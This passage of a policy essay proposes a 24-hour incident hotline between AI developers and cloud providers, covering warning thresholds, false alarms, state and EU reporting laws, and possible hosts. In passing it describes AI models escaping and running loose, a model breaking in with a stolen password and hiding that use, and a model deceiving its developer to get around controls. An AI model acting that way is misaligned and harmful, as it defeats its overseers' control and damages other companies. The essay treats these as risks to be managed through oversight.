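Suppose, for illustration, that B would avoid a loss of $20 million by acting on a true warning. Suspending one account costs $100,000 in lost work, so B should do it if the warning has more than a 0.5 percent chance of being true. If an intruder is already inside and B has to take a whole service offline, at a cost of $4 million, that chance should exceed 20 percent.

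B may also be able to check first. Suppose a check takes an hour, costs almost nothing and shows for certain whether there is an intruder, but a real intruder would do $2 million of the damage in that hour.

False alarms change the answer. If six of the last ten warnings were true, B might put *p* at 60 percent. If careless or malicious members then add 90 false alarms, only six warnings in 100 are true, and *p* falls to 6 percent. B's expected gain from each response, compared with doing nothing, would be:

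| Response | 60% of warnings true | 6% of warnings true |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend the account at once | $11.9 million | $1.1 million |
| Take the service offline at once | $8 million | −$2.8 million |
| Check for an hour, then take it offline if the warning is true | $8.4 million | $0.84 million |

For example, if 60% of warnings are true, taking the service offline at once is worth 0.6 × 20 − 4 = 8, while checking first is worth 0.6 × (20 − 2 − 4) = 8.4.

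The false alarms therefore make immediate shutdown a mistake, but suspending an account is still clearly worthwhile, and checking the warnings is still useful. In practice the damage would be worse than calculated, because tired staff won't check the hundredth warning as carefully as the tenth. Mengesha writes more generally that false positives erode credibility and false negatives let harm build up unnoticed.

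B will also tend to count only its own losses. If the stolen password exposes B's customers to another $20 million of damage, counting that damage doubles *L* and halves both thresholds. This is a good reason to put the duty to suspend an account in the contract instead of leaving the decision to B.

### Leaks, false alarms and collusion

A company's lawyers will worry first about disclosure, because a hotline log could be shown to a jury, as private messages were in Musk's lawsuit. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) exempts incident reports to California's Office of Emergency Services from the state's public records law, and the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) contains a similar exemption. But these exemptions cover reports to the state and don't protect messages between companies.

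The best defence is a message that would do little harm if read out in court, such as an account name, a time and a request. A's 3:40 message about its own model could be damaging. Some companies would hold such a message back until their lawyers had approved it, and no form can entirely prevent that, but they would already have sent the account name.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests anonymising or aggregating incident details so that organisations can share them without exposing proprietary information. This is useful for spreading the lessons afterward, but it would not work in the first hour of a crisis, when another company needs to know whose logs to ask for.

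A rival could also misuse the line by sending a false warning the night before B launches a product. The signature would show who sent it, and a contract could provide for expulsion and damages. B can limit the harm by starting with cheap, reversible steps and checking the warning before it does anything expensive. An exaggerated warning would be harder to punish than an invented one, because the sender could claim to have been cautious. The members would probably have to tolerate some exaggeration, since companies that fear punishment for honest mistakes will call too late.

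The warnings themselves carry little antitrust risk and have no field for prices or launch dates. Collusion is a greater danger in the follow-up calls, so companies could keep product managers off those calls and have an outside lawyer read the logs every few months.

In *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, Ruhl (2024) suggested that the two governments might notify each other of major training runs. A hotline between competing companies should not include these notifications, because the companies would be exchanging business plans.

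A better form or contract does least to answer the objection that a hotline gives false reassurance. Executives and regulators may think the hotline has solved a problem when it has only given companies a way to contact each other. The Future Society (2026), a non-profit that works on AI governance, described the problem in its report on a 2025 meeting in Athens: "Response capacity exists on paper only". Unannounced drills would help, particularly if the members published how often each desk answered in time, because a bad record could embarrass a company.

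Even a perfect record in drills would not show that the line prevented harm. Ruhl notes that government hotlines are hard to assess because most of the messages are secret and nobody can know what would have happened without the hotlines. A company can also share only what it knows, so OpenAI's duty desk would have had nothing to send for most of the time that its models were loose in July 2026.

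### Existing legal duties to report

Developers already have to report some incidents to governments, so a hotline might look like duplication. The deadlines vary a good deal.

| Rules | Deadline | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | When the developer discovers the incident (for the 24-hour rule, the risk) |
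| New York, from January 1, 2027 | 72 hours, or 24 hours for the same imminent risk | When the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or has facts that support a reasonable belief (for the 24-hour rule, when it discovers the risk) |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | When the developer becomes aware that its model was involved |

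New York's deadline is much stricter than the other American one. Penalties there start at $1 million and can reach $3 million for later violations, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The law firm warns that the federal government may challenge both state laws.

Even 72 hours is a long time to leave a stolen password working, and neither state would require developers to report most stolen passwords. Both laws use nearly the same definition of a critical safety incident. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Catastrophic harm (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage) also counts. The remaining category is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially raises catastrophic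 risk. A model that hid its use of B's password might fall into that category, but not if the developer had designed the test to provoke such behaviour.

The European rules are broader. The Code of Practice mentions cyberattacks, so a break-in by A's model could require a report within five days. The Code is voluntary, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, but following it is one way to comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act's *Recital 115* calls for developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The European Commission's power to enforce the rules for such models was due to begin on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

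Under the section reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, California officials may share these reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies, but the list does not include the company in danger. A hotline would duplicate some paperwork, which the desks could reduce by reusing their logs, but it would reach that company, which may never see these reports.

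The law could also discourage companies from using the line. B's 3 a.m. message about the midnight login gave A a reason to suspect its own model. If the incident was serious enough, that message could start A's deadline for reporting it under New York law or the European Code, so a cautious lawyer might advise A not to ask what B had found.

The Commission has tried to make reporting less frightening by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. In *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, act legal doubts whether that will hold in practice. Lawmakers could help by requiring regulators to count a prompt warning to the victim in a company's favour when they set a penalty.

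### Who would run the line

Somebody has to keep the directory, oversee the exchange of keys, run the drills and track down people outside working hours, including the founder of a small cloud company. The Frontier Model Forum is an obvious candidate, though it would have to admit organizations likely to be harmed in a crisis as well as developers, and pay for night staff.

*AI Security Priorities* favours a dedicated body, such as an ISAC for AI, which could also write joint plans for incidents that affect several organisations. This seems the better choice if the companies will fund it. The host could keep contact details current and measure response times without seeing every message, and step in only when a desk failed to answer or a warning concerned a non-member.

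The standards body that Demis Hassabis proposed in July 2026 would have wider membership. Its rules would apply to the most capable models from any country, whether open or closed, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. But it would also test models before release and could coordinate a slowdown. A company may not want to report an escaped model to the body that will decide whether it can sell its next one.

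A government agency would have a similar difficulty. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, might still be the right place to send copies, since Karson and Koh describe it as the government's primary contact with frontier developers. New York will also collect contact details from the largest developers, but those are for official inquiries, and the people listed may well be unreachable at night.

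### Chinese and open-weight developers

Chinese developers could be better prepared than their absence from the Forum suggests. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China is extending its four-phase national emergency system (prevention, warning, response and recovery) to advanced AI. Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that, besides its duty roster, it had a 24-hour protocol for contacting government agencies.

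That protocol would worry an American company, which would have to assume that a warning to a Chinese rival might reach Beijing, and the Chinese company would assume the same about Washington. So the first exchanges should be limited to details that neither government would much want, such as the name of a compromised account, a network address and a time. Lawyers could check this short form against export controls in advance.

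Karson and Koh's principles for a line between the two governments would mostly suit companies as well. They recommend a voluntary channel that carries only technical facts, is used regularly and is run by civilian agencies. They would use other channels to deal with hostile acts by states. Companies should probably keep complaints about distillation off the line too, because DeepSeek would be unlikely to trust a desk that also kept records on it.

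An international host might make membership easier. FIRST, the association that maintains the Traffic Light labels, already brings together incident response teams from many countries, though nobody appears to have proposed it as the host. The planned government channel between Washington and Beijing could serve as a fallback if a company did not answer.

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, can't switch off a copy that attacks another company from a rented server. But their engineers might recognise the model's typical behaviour in that company's logs and suggest how to block it.

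A cloud provider can disconnect a rented server within minutes, so cloud providers need duty desks on the hotline as much as developers do. Platforms like Hugging Face need them too, because they can stop offering a dangerous or tampered model for download. Copies already downloaded will keep running, often on machines whose owners have no duty desk and don't know that anyone is trying to reach them.
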